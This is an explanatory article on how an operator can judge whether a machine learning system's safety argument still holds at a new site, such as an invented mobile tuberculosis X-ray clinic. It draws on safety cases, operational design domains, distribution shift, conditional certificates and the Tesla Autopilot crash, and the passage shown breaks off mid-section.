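# Judging whether a machine learning system's safety argument still holds in a new operating environment

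## What a safety argument promises and how a new environment can break it

An assurance argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers also call it a safety case or an assurance case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which took it up in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing followed, each after disasters of its own. The practice now extends to machine learning. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also keep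 monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The phrase "in a stated environment" matters because a regulator or hospital board approves a system on the strength of its safety argument, and someone later moves the system elsewhere. This is often the operator, meaning the person or team that uses the system on site and has no specialist knowledge of machine learning. The operator then has to judge whether the argument still holds in the new environment.

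### A trained model and the argument for it

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a trained model gets its behavior from examples. To build one that reads chest X-rays, developers gather many images, label each as showing tuberculosis or not, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the labels. No one defines what tuberculosis looks like. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) count this lack of a definition among the key difficulties in making such systems safe. Because developers have no written rule to inspect, they rely heavily on the model's recorded results on test cases that were not used in training.

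That record is one part of a larger argument. KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022) illustrates the parts with an electrical product. The top claim is that the product is safe. It rests on a narrower claim, that the electrical hazard is under control, which rests on the power cable being intact, which rests on the insulation being adequate. Claims that aren't broken down further need evidence, such as a test report. Some of these steps hold only under assumptions, which are statements about the system's surroundings or users that the argument takes as true and does not prove. The assumptions here include that the user has experience and that currents stay below a certain level. If a beginner uses the product, the report on the insulation is still accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows from it.

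Assurance arguments fall short of proof, and some are poor, so an operator may inherit a weak one before anything about the environment has changed. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases mainly because they look sensible, and that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. A review after the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to how preparing a safety case can become mere paperwork.

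Even a good safety argument applies only to a limited range of environments. McDermid and colleagues point out that a humanoid robot that assists people in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, yet the hazards differ. For trained models, measured performance can also change with the environment. Diagnostic software, for example, is often judged by its sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Both numbers depend on the test patients as well as the model, so they can change when the patients change, even if the software stays the same.

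*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays and reports both failures and successes. In one early study, a measure of how well the software ranks sick patients above healthy ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.85 on images from the model's own source to 0.71 on images from outside. In a later study across five countries, a product reached 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity, but only at a cut-off that the researchers had fitted to those same patients. An operator therefore cannot tell from the original test results alone whether the software will work well in a new setting.

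### Operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which its developers designed it to work safely. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions might include road types, speeds and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending it to AI systems generally, because without stated limits on use, there are too many possible risks to assess. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, similarly ties its idea of AI assurance to a "declared operational domain".

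A written ODD is only as complete as its writers' understanding. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) argues that experts can write good ODDs when they understand the system and its surroundings, but that this gets harder as real-world systems get more complex. A new site could match every line of the document and still differ in a way nobody thought to list.

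An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a different concept, despite the similar abbreviation. It is a single input unlike those in the model's training data, such as an unreadable image, or an image of a small child's chest for a model trained on adults. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that even one bad input can lead to a confident but wrong prediction. The software still returns a score unless somebody has added a check for unfamiliar inputs.

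The operational design domain (ODD) and the training data can cover different cases. An adult at a hospital that the safety argument covers may have a rare implant that appears in no training image. That patient is inside the ODD, but the X-ray is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is also possible for an adult at a clinic outside the ODD to have an X-ray like thousands in the training set.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

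Besides single odd images, another worry is a change in the whole stream of cases, which can happen without any one image looking strange. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Guan and colleagues divide it into three kinds, as do Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. X denotes the input (here, the X-ray), Y the right answer (tuberculosis or not), and P(Y | X) the probability of the answer given the input.

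Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the diagnostic logic unchanged. A given X-ray still supports the same diagnosis, but the mix of X-rays is different. This wouldn't hurt a perfect model, but real models tend to perform worse on kinds of inputs that were rare in training.

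Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. In an outbreak, for example, more patients are sick, but sick patients look the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X). New clinical guidelines can cause it by assigning a different diagnosis to the same findings. Past tuberculosis can also cause it, because the disease leaves scars that can look like active illness. Chen and colleagues report that one product had a specificity of 87.3% among South Africans who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% among those who had. In a district where many people have recovered from the disease, the same shadow on the lung is much weaker evidence that someone is ill now.

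A move to a new environment rarely involves only one category of shift. A new scanner may change how diseased lungs appear, which alters P(X | Y). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this conditional shift. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' rule, because any given image is less likely to show disease when disease is rare. The categories are mainly useful for suggesting what to look for.

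Any of these changes can happen without producing an error message. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), an account of running imaging software at six hospitals, describes models as degrading "silently" when patients, scanners and clinical habits change.

### What the operator has to work with

A developer who suspected a shift would compare the new data with the training data and score the model against the correct answers, but an operator often can't do either.

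The training data usually stay with the manufacturer, and public descriptions of the evidence give little detail. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the official summaries for 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by July 2023. More than half gave no sample size, 81.6% did not give the number of sites, and 95.5% left out the patients' demographics. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. A manufacturer might tell a customer more on request, but someone relying on the public record often can't tell whether the test patients resembled their own.

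Dolin and colleagues note that the correct answers needed to check a system's output are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable after deployment. In tuberculosis screening, the confirming test is a laboratory analysis of sputum, and programs commonly order it only for people whom the software has flagged. If the software misses someone with tuberculosis, that person goes home and no record shows the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that a program that rarely tests unflagged people cannot establish that a negative result is safe. Staff also have to find time for this checking while patients wait to be seen.

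### A mobile clinic (an invented example)

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, a study from Manila, describes software that marks signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays and can help where few specialists are available to read them. Such software is in use, but the following clinic and its numbers are invented.

The invented tool gives each X-ray a score and flags the patient if the score passes a threshold. Its developers tested it on adults at three hospitals with fixed X-ray machines and measured a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 88%. Its assurance argument requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. A health service now wants to put the tool in a mobile clinic with a portable machine. The clinic sees 40 patients a day, some of them teenagers, and 5% of its patients have tuberculosis.

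Evidence from real programs suggests that a move could use up the seven-percentage-point margin between 92% and 85%. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over in Uganda, using portable X-ray machines and a commercial product. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1%, which would fail the invented tool's requirement. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% but cut specificity from 94.8% to 83.6%. For these estimates, they assumed that 0.1% of the people with the lowest scores, who gave no sputum, would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold would be 65.6%.

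The evidence on the effect of the X-ray machine is less clear. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared five X-ray systems in South Africa and Lesotho. With the newer version of the software, the threshold needed for 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 across the machines, on a scale of 0 to 100. A threshold that suits a machine with high scores would miss patients on one with low scores. But the data for the machine that needed 39 included only 17 people with tuberculosis, the machines served different groups of patients, and differences in overall accuracy between machines were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The portable machine needed a threshold of 28, which is within the range of the others.

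The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends such software only for people aged 15 or older, based on low-certainty evidence. That recommendation covers a 16-year-old at the hypothetical clinic but not a 13-year-old, and the tool's own test data covers neither.

Now suppose the portable images are as good as the hospital ones, the tool works as well on teenagers as on adults, and sensitivity and specificity remain exactly 92% and 88%. The only remaining difference is prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Say it was 20% at the hospitals. The arithmetic for every 1,000 patients is as follows.

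| Per 1,000 patients | Invented hospitals (20% prevalence) | Invented clinic (5% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Have tuberculosis | 200 | 50 |
| Have it and are flagged | 184 | 46 |
| Do not have tuberculosis | 800 | 950 |
| Do not have it but are flagged | 96 | 114 |
| All flagged patients | 280 | 160 |
| Share of flagged patients with the disease | about 66% | about 29% |

With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the share in the last row is Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)). The model has not changed, but there are fewer sick people to flag correctly and more healthy people to flag by mistake.

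Whether this breaks the assurance argument depends on its claims. The sensitivity requirement is still met, since 46 out of 50 is 92%. But suppose the argument also claims that most flagged patients have tuberculosis, to justify the hospitals' practice of isolating them before the sputum result comes back. That claim is false at the clinic, where the tool flags six or seven people on a typical day and about two of them are ill. For 66% of flagged patients to have tuberculosis, as at the hospitals, the tool would need a specificity of about 97.5% at the clinic's 5% prevalence. If a flag leads only to a cheap sputum test, the extra false alarms may be tolerable. Unflagged patients are less likely to have the disease at the clinic (about 0.5%) than at the hospitals (about 2.2%).

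Single-number summaries of accuracy can change in the same way. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of a classifier whose Matthews correlation coefficient, a common measure, drops from 0.70 to 0.56 when disease becomes rarer, with sensitivity and specificity held fixed. In the Ugandan program, where screening found tuberculosis in fewer than 1% of participants, even a very high score was usually a false alarm. Of the 1,148 people with scores of 0.9 or more and a sputum result, 272 tested positive.

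## Finding the conditions the argument depends on

At the hypothetical clinic, lower prevalence meant that most flagged patients no longer had tuberculosis, but the tool still flagged at least 85% of the people who did. To tell which claim would fail, an operator has to know which one depends on prevalence. The operator of a real system needs to know which claims depend on each condition in the argument, and who could check whether that condition holds at the new site.

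### How an argument records its conditions

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, published version 3 of the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

Each claim, or "goal", sits in a rectangle. Solid-headed arrows lead from it to the narrower claims that support it, and eventually to circles that refer to evidence. Hollow-headed arrows lead to the conditions on a claim. A condition may be context, which sets the claim's scope, such as by naming a group of patients, or an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Assumptions go in ovals marked with an A.

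In words, a small fragment of the invented tool's argument might look like this:

- Goal 1: The tool is safe enough to screen patients for tuberculosis.
  - Context of Goal 1: adult patients at three hospitals with fixed X-ray machines.
  - Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: The tool flags at least 85% of patients who have tuberculosis.
    - Evidence: the test report, with a sensitivity of 92%.
  - Goal 3, supporting Goal 1: Most flagged patients have tuberculosis, so it is reasonable to isolate them before the sputum result.
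    - Assumption of Goal 3: about one patient in five has tuberculosis.
    - Evidence: the test report, in which 66% of flagged patients had the disease.

Under SCSC's rules, a context or assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument below that claim and need not be repeated. This keeps diagrams readable, but the conditions on a test result may be several levels above it. To find them, a reader starts at the evidence and follows the arrows up to the top claim, noting every context and assumption on the way. The path from the 92% figure goes through Goal 2 to Goal 1, and the conditions along it are adults, hospital patients and fixed machines. The assumption about one patient in five is not on this path because it is attached to Goal 3. So, as far as the written argument goes, a drop in prevalence does not invalidate the sensitivity claim.

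A GSN diagram only records what its authors assert, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true. Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* argued that definitions of the context element allow several interpretations, so readers may trust a system more than they should. The fragment above has this problem. "Adult patients at three hospitals" could be a limit on where anyone may use the tool, which would rule out the clinic, or just a description of where the developers tested it, which would leave open whether the clinic may use it. An operator would have to ask the developers which they meant.

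### Where developers write the conditions down

Two methods from the University of York specify which documents should contain the conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for arguing that a machine learning component is safe. Developers start from a description of the operating environment, which for a cancer screening system must cover the clinical pathway and how closely an independent clinician checks the output. A separate description of the component lists the permitted types and configurations of X-ray machine, because performance may vary between them.

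Later documents add detail. The data requirements state what the developers assumed about the environment when they chose their data. For example, one requirement in AMLAS is that every X-ray be representative of machine types A, B and C, the types used in UK hospitals. If the developers used data from a similar but not identical setting, a data generation log records their reasons for considering it valid. Another log lists the errors they expect the model to make. An operator can ask for each of these documents by name, and a developer who used a different method may have equivalents.

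AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2022) covers the system around it. SACE describes the operating context in three parts: what the system does on its own, the situations it may meet, and an Operational Domain Model, a broader name for the operational design domain (ODD). SACE is meant for systems that make decisions without direct human control. An X-ray tool that leaves the decision to staff falls partly outside it, but the advice on describing the context still applies.

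Much of that advice concerns the level of detail. Suppose the domain model for an office robot includes "doors". A robot that navigates by laser may fail to detect a translucent door, so the model should also specify the material. Similarly, "X-ray machine" could be too coarse a term if portable and fixed machines produce different images. SACE also warns that a domain can have gaps. Its example is a tumor-detection tool that, because of missing training data, suits only patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. Someone who remembered the range as "40 to 85" would use the tool on a 55-year-old without evidence that it works at that age.

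### Turning conditions into questions

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose a way to keep most of a safety argument after something changes. They focus mainly on retraining, which in effect produces a new model. Under current practice, developers would have to repeat the full assurance process for that model.

Under transfer assurance, engineers first go through the contexts, assumptions and other elements of the argument and ask what change in the world would invalidate each one. They then design monitors for those changes. For example, if the developers trained a speech recognizer on adult voices, the argument includes that fact as a context element, and the system needs a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alert, experts judge how much of the argument the change affects, and the developers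 redo only the affected parts.

An alert need not lead to retraining. Picardi and colleagues note that restricting the system's use may be enough if this keeps it away from the situations that caused the alert. Transfer assurance is still a proposal that lacks some important parts, however. They admit that there is no guidance on when to restrict a system and when to collect new data, and that they have not yet worked out how to assure a model that developers retrain in steps.

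The clinic uses the same model in a new place, so the final stage matters less, but an operator can carry out the first stage by hand. For each piece of evidence, the operator collects the conditions above it in the diagram and rewrites each one as a yes-or-no question about the new site. Next to each question, the operator writes the claim that is in doubt if the answer is no. The context of Goal 1 becomes at least three questions, about the patient's age, the type of machine and whether the clinic's patients resemble the hospitals' patients.

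Some assumptions are stricter than the claim they support. The invented argument assumes that one patient in five has tuberculosis, but the claim is only that most flagged patients have it. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, more than half of flagged patients have the disease whenever prevalence is above (1 − Sp) / (Se + 1 − Sp). For the invented tool this is 0.12 / 1.04, or about 11.5%. At a hospital with a prevalence of 15%, the assumption would be false but the claim would still be true. It is worth asking developers how much each assumption can be relaxed before the claim becomes false, because people tend to overestimate the damage from a change. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which analyses of how changes affect safety cases tended to be overly pessimistic.

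Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest sorting claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain. The uncertain category is useful to operators too, because they will often not know whether a claim still holds and could easily treat an uncertain claim as valid.

### Who can answer each question

An operator can answer some questions directly. The patient's age is in the records, the machine's model number is on its casing, and the staff can tell the operator what they do with a flagged patient.

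Other questions, such as those about prevalence and image sharpness, need a measurement. Nobody can tell by looking at a waiting room whether 5% or 15% of patients have tuberculosis. A measurement is only useful with a limit to compare it to, and the limit usually has to come from the developers. Picardi and colleagues describe a road-sign classifier whose developers had measured how its accuracy falls as fog thickens. With those results, a simple moisture sensor on the car can show when the classifier is outside its safe range.

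Sometimes no instrument measures a condition directly, so a proxy is needed. SACE gives the example of a self-driving car whose domain model sets a maximum rain intensity. The car has no dedicated rain gauge, but its wipers switch to their fast setting at an intensity below that maximum, so the fast setting can serve as the limit. The proxy is acceptable because it errs on the side of caution.

Only the developers can answer some questions, such as who was in the test data and which errors they found. These questions are risky for an operator because common sense seems enough to answer them. A nurse might reasonably assume that a tuberculosis tool was tested on patients with scarred lungs, and be wrong.

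### Guarantees with conditions attached

Developers could also work out in advance which claims still hold when a condition fails. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, which record this. A ConSert ranks several guarantees from best to worst and states the conditions each requires. Safety experts or an independent body check the underlying argument before issuing the certificate. The equipment then checks the conditions automatically on site.

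Their example is a round baler, a farm machine that can take control of the tractor it is attached to. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself from a standstill. The danger is greater near housing, where bystanders are more often around, so the safety requirement there is stricter than in remote fields. The certificate offers three guarantees:

- The best one allows full automation.
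- The middle one allows full automation only in certain areas, which the system could identify from satellite positioning and a map.
- The default guarantee always holds, but allows only very constrained operation, for example without automated steering.

Each guarantee is a Boolean function whose inputs are conditions that are either true or false, and whose output is whether the guarantee holds. A simplified certificate for the invented X-ray tool might read as follows.

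| What staff may do with a flag | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Isolate the patient and order a sputum test | Adult patient AND tested type of machine AND prevalence of at least 12% |
| Order a sputum test, without isolation | Adult patient AND tested type of machine |
| Move the X-ray up the queue for a radiologist, who reads all of them | None |

The clinic's portable machine is not a tested type, so only the last row of the table applies to the clinic. If the developers tested that machine successfully, the middle row would apply to adults, while the last row would still apply to teenagers. The operator could apply the table without understanding the argument.

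This is attractive, but Schneider and colleagues themselves say that ConSerts lack the required maturity, and they leave uncertain or partly observable conditions to later work. Prevalence is one such condition. A clinic that finds tuberculosis in 6 of its first 50 patients has a measured prevalence of 12%, but the true figure could easily be 6% or 20%. A ConSert also covers only the conditions that its developers thought of.

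### What operators receive

Most operators probably never see a GSN diagram, although Habli and colleagues include users, from clinicians to the general public, in the audience for their work on safety cases. Operators of medical devices usually receive the labelling instead, which includes the intended use, instructions and warnings.

Researchers have designed documents specifically for machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its performance for different groups. *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (Sendak et al., 2020) introduced a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, with sections on performance, directions for use and warnings. Companies that build general-purpose AI models publish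 longer "system cards", which also report safety tests.

Some evidence suggests that such documents suit specialists better than other readers. Crisan and colleagues, in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), observed that model documentation mainly addresses people with expertise in machine learning. They interviewed 30 people, including analysts without that expertise, who were working with different versions of a card, and concluded that careful design and interactive features matter for non-experts. Such interviews can reveal what confuses people, but they don't measure how often an operator with a card would correctly judge that a system is unsuitable for a new site.

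Even a clear label rarely shows which claim depends on a condition such as "for use in adults". Without that information, the operator can't tell whether using the tool on a 17-year-old would slightly raise the number of false alarms or leave most cases of tuberculosis undetected. The questions above are partly meant to get this information from the manufacturer.

### The assumption nobody wrote down

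Because the procedure starts from written conditions, it may miss the most important one, as a written ODD may. Suppose that patients came to the three invented hospitals because they felt ill. Those with tuberculosis would mostly have had advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. The mobile clinic invites everyone, and half of its patients with tuberculosis have early disease. If the tool's sensitivity is 92% for advanced disease and 70% for early disease, its overall sensitivity at the clinic is 81%, which is below the required 85%. The tool would fail this requirement even if the age limit, the type of machine and the prevalence were all as the argument states.

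Hawkins and colleagues mention in AMLAS that models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to admission criteria. Those criteria differ between hospitals and depend on how many beds are free.

One way to find these conditions is to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of an argument. According to a GSN vocabulary from fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater can target a context or an assumption as well as a claim or a piece of evidence. For each element of the diagram, the searcher asks how it could be false, or how it could be true and still fail to support the claim above it. In the invented case, "The test report shows 92%" is true, but it doesn't support the claim at a clinic whose patients have an earlier stage of the disease.

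*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgment and the possible damage to the argument. The records of dismissed defeaters could be especially valuable to an operator. Perhaps the developers considered early disease and dismissed it because hospital patients usually have symptoms. That reason was good at the hospitals but doesn't hold at the clinic. If the assumption is recorded, someone can see that the question needs reopening.

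People who did not write the argument can also review it. Software can check that a diagram is complete, for instance that every claim leads to evidence, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that such tools give limited help with the content. SACE recommends that a range of experienced stakeholders review the list of operating situations, and that developers compare it with data from systems already in use. The reviewers should also include staff at the new site, since a local nurse may know that half the district has had tuberculosis before. Review can turn into the rubber-stamping that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call "paper safety". Hawkins and colleagues concede in SACE that a complex, open environment has too many possible situations to specify in full, so no search will find them all.

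Language models might help with the search. The research so far is mostly aimed at engineers, and much of it used GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters* calls using language models to find defeaters promising, but says the tools have limited coverage and rely on human judgment. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which covers the review of finished assurance cases, says earlier researchers had used language models to write cases and find defeaters but had not tried to automate review. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses the resulting need to sort good machine-written defeaters from bad ones. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) think such models can point out missing assumptions, but want engineers to treat them as assistants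 and check their output.

An operator could give a current language model the manufacturer's documents and ask it to turn every condition into a plain question and suggest what the developers might have overlooked. A poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes. Asking the model to answer the questions is dangerous. If no document records whether the test included people with early disease, no language model can determine this, however capable it is, and a confident "yes" would be worse than no answer.

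### The clinic's list

The following list might come from the invented tool's written argument, the developers' other documents and a short search for defeaters. The fourth column gives the claim that a "no" answer would put in doubt.

| Question | Source | Who or what can answer it | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient an adult? | Context of Goal 1 | Operator, from the patient's records | Both claims |
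| Is the X-ray machine a tested type? | Context of Goal 1 | Operator, with the developers' list of machines | Flags at least 85% of people with the disease |
| Are the software version and threshold the same as in the test? | Component description | Operator, from the settings screen | Both claims |
| Do staff take the same action after a flag as at the hospitals? | Environment description | Operator | Isolation is reasonable |
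| Are exposure and sharpness within the range of the test images? | Data requirements | Image measurements, with limits from the developers | Flags at least 85% of people with the disease |
| Is prevalence at least 12%? | Assumption of Goal 3, loosened | Laboratory results | Most flagged patients have the disease |
| Did the test include enough people with early disease? | Search for defeaters | Developers | Flags at least 85% of people with the disease |
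| Did the test include enough people with scars from past tuberculosis? | Search for defeaters | Developers | Most flagged patients have the disease |

Answering the last two questions takes information from both the developers and the clinic. Only the developers know how many people with early disease or old scars were in their test, and only the clinic can find out how many such people it sees. They need to compare these figures before they can judge what counts as "enough".

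## Comparing the new place with the stated operating conditions

Most questions on the clinic's list are about whether some feature of the clinic is within limits the developers set. Ideally, the developers have collected those limits in an operational design domain (ODD), which an operator can compare with the site line by line. This takes little expertise and can quickly rule out an unsuitable site, but a site that passes may still be unsafe.

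### What an ODD contains

Ryan and McDermid's *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* quotes the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. An ODD covers the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on place, weather and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

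A typical entry names an attribute of the surroundings, such as rainfall, and gives a permitted range. Other entries are exclusions, such as "no snow". Standards bodies publish checklists of attributes so that developers don't have to think of them all. For road vehicles, the British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 sort the attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

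The aviation agency EASA has adapted SAE's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) to the machine learning part of a larger system. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that this leaves open whether to set the limits for the whole aircraft, in terms such as position and weather, or for the model's input, in terms such as image brightness and contrast. Cappi and colleagues, whose work they describe, connected the two for software that finds the runway during landing. The aircraft's position and the camera's geometry determine where the runway appears in the image, so the engineers could translate limits on the approach into limits on the images and check whether a set of landing images represented the ODD.

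The X-ray tool also has both kinds of limit, one on the site and one on the input. Anyone can check that the site uses a fixed X-ray machine, but checking that the input's brightness is within the tested range takes software.

A medical device may come without a document called an ODD, so the operator has to assemble one from the labelling and whatever test results the manufacturer will share. If the ODD doesn't mention patients in wheelchairs, the developers may have found that posture makes no difference, or they may never have thought about it. Until they say which, it is more cautious to treat anything unmentioned as outside the ODD.

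### Going through the lines

For each attribute, the operator writes down the permitted range, then the condition at the new site, and marks the result as inside, outside or unknown. For the invented X-ray tool, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Invented clinic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 or older | Mostly adults, some teenagers | Inside for adults, outside for teenagers |
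| X-ray machine | Three fixed models | A portable model | Outside |
| Posture | Standing | Standing | Inside |
| Image brightness | A range measured by the developers | Not yet measured | Unknown |
| Past lung surgery | Excluded | Missing from the clinic's records | Unknown |
| Prevalence, if staff isolate flagged patients | At least 12% | 5% | Outside |

The assessor has to check each "outside" result against the claim it affects, rather than add the results up into a score. A site that is inside on nine attributes and outside on the tenth isn't 90% safe, because the sensitivity figure may depend on the tenth.

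If the new place is outside the ODD, the developers' argument no longer supports using the system there, so the operator needs other evidence, such as a local test. This doesn't mean that the system will fail. Dario and colleagues note that performance might decrease beyond the ODD without necessarily causing a safety problem.

The attributes also need checking at different times. Checking the type of machine once at the start is enough until someone replaces it. Age needs checking for every patient. Brightness and prevalence can drift, so a result from March may be wrong by September.

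### Deciding what "unknown" means

The team should decide how to treat unknown attributes before filling in the table. Once a health service has hired staff and announced dates, everyone involved has a reason to read "unknown" as "probably fine".

Treating every unknown attribute as outside the stated operating conditions is the safest rule for the argument, but it can harm patients by delaying use of the tool. Waiting does little harm if an expert would otherwise read every X-ray, but it leaves people with tuberculosis undiagnosed if there would otherwise be no screening. The team can therefore use different rules for different attributes, provided that it writes down who will find each answer, by when, and what staff will do until then.

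At the invented clinic, a technician could measure the brightness of 50 trial images before opening day, and the clinic would not use the tool until the results were in. Past surgery has to be checked patient by patient, so staff ask everyone about it. Anyone who isn't sure is treated as outside the stated conditions, and a radiologist reads that X-ray instead. If 3 of the 40 daily patients are unsure, this rule adds three radiologist readings a day, a workload the service can judge in advance.

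### Limits that exist only in the manual

An ODD does not protect people if users can ignore it or have never read it. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla on a highway near Williston, Florida, struck a truck that was turning left across its path, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the role of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance package, and reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. This limitation matters much less on roads that vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps, and Tesla's manual advised owners to use Autopilot only on those roads. The highway near Williston was not such a road, but the driver could still turn Autopilot on.

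The car could have checked whether it was on a road Autopilot was meant for, because it already used satellite positioning, commercial road data and a camera that reads speed signs to identify the type of road. Tesla made Autopilot's operation depend on seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead, but not on the type of road.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. KQED reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, thought manufacturers should be able to create the safeguards with satellite mapping.

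Progress was slow. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of its hands-off warnings depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. The NTSB later repeated its request to NHTSA, which replied in June (NHTSA, 2020). In March 2026, the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, still found an overall lack of federal guidelines for putting partial automation into cars. The NTSB then asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines, including maximum speeds based on what a system can do.

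### Do users know the limits?

The Williston driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used the automation. The NTSB concluded that his pattern of use indicated a lack of understanding of the system's limits. But it also wrote that he either didn't know of the manual's guidance or didn't heed it, and the car's data can't show which. To respect an operational design domain (ODD), a driver has to know the limit, notice that the road is outside it, and act on that. Investigators can rarely tell from a crash record which of these steps failed.

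One driver's behavior is also weak evidence about drivers in general. The NTSB cited 2016 research by McDonald and others as evidence that drivers lack a complete understanding of advanced automation and its limitations. A survey in which most owners recited the rule correctly would show that they knew the rule, but not that they could apply it on the road. The same is true of staff who supervise vehicles remotely and may see the road only through the vehicle's cameras. A better test would show people a series of real situations and count how often they correctly judge whether the system is within its limits.

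In comments quoted by the NTSB, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, argued that driving systems should enforce their own operational design domain rather than rely on users to do it. This works even if users don't know the limits, are distracted or won't comply. But the software can also lock users out by mistake, for instance when its map is out of date. An X-ray tool that locks itself on any untested machine would stay locked at the clinic even after a successful local test, unless the manufacturer provided a way to add the machine to its list of tested machines.

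### What automatic monitors can sense

An ODD monitor is software that checks during use whether conditions are within the written limits. Dario and colleagues distinguish it from an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which compares inputs with the training data.

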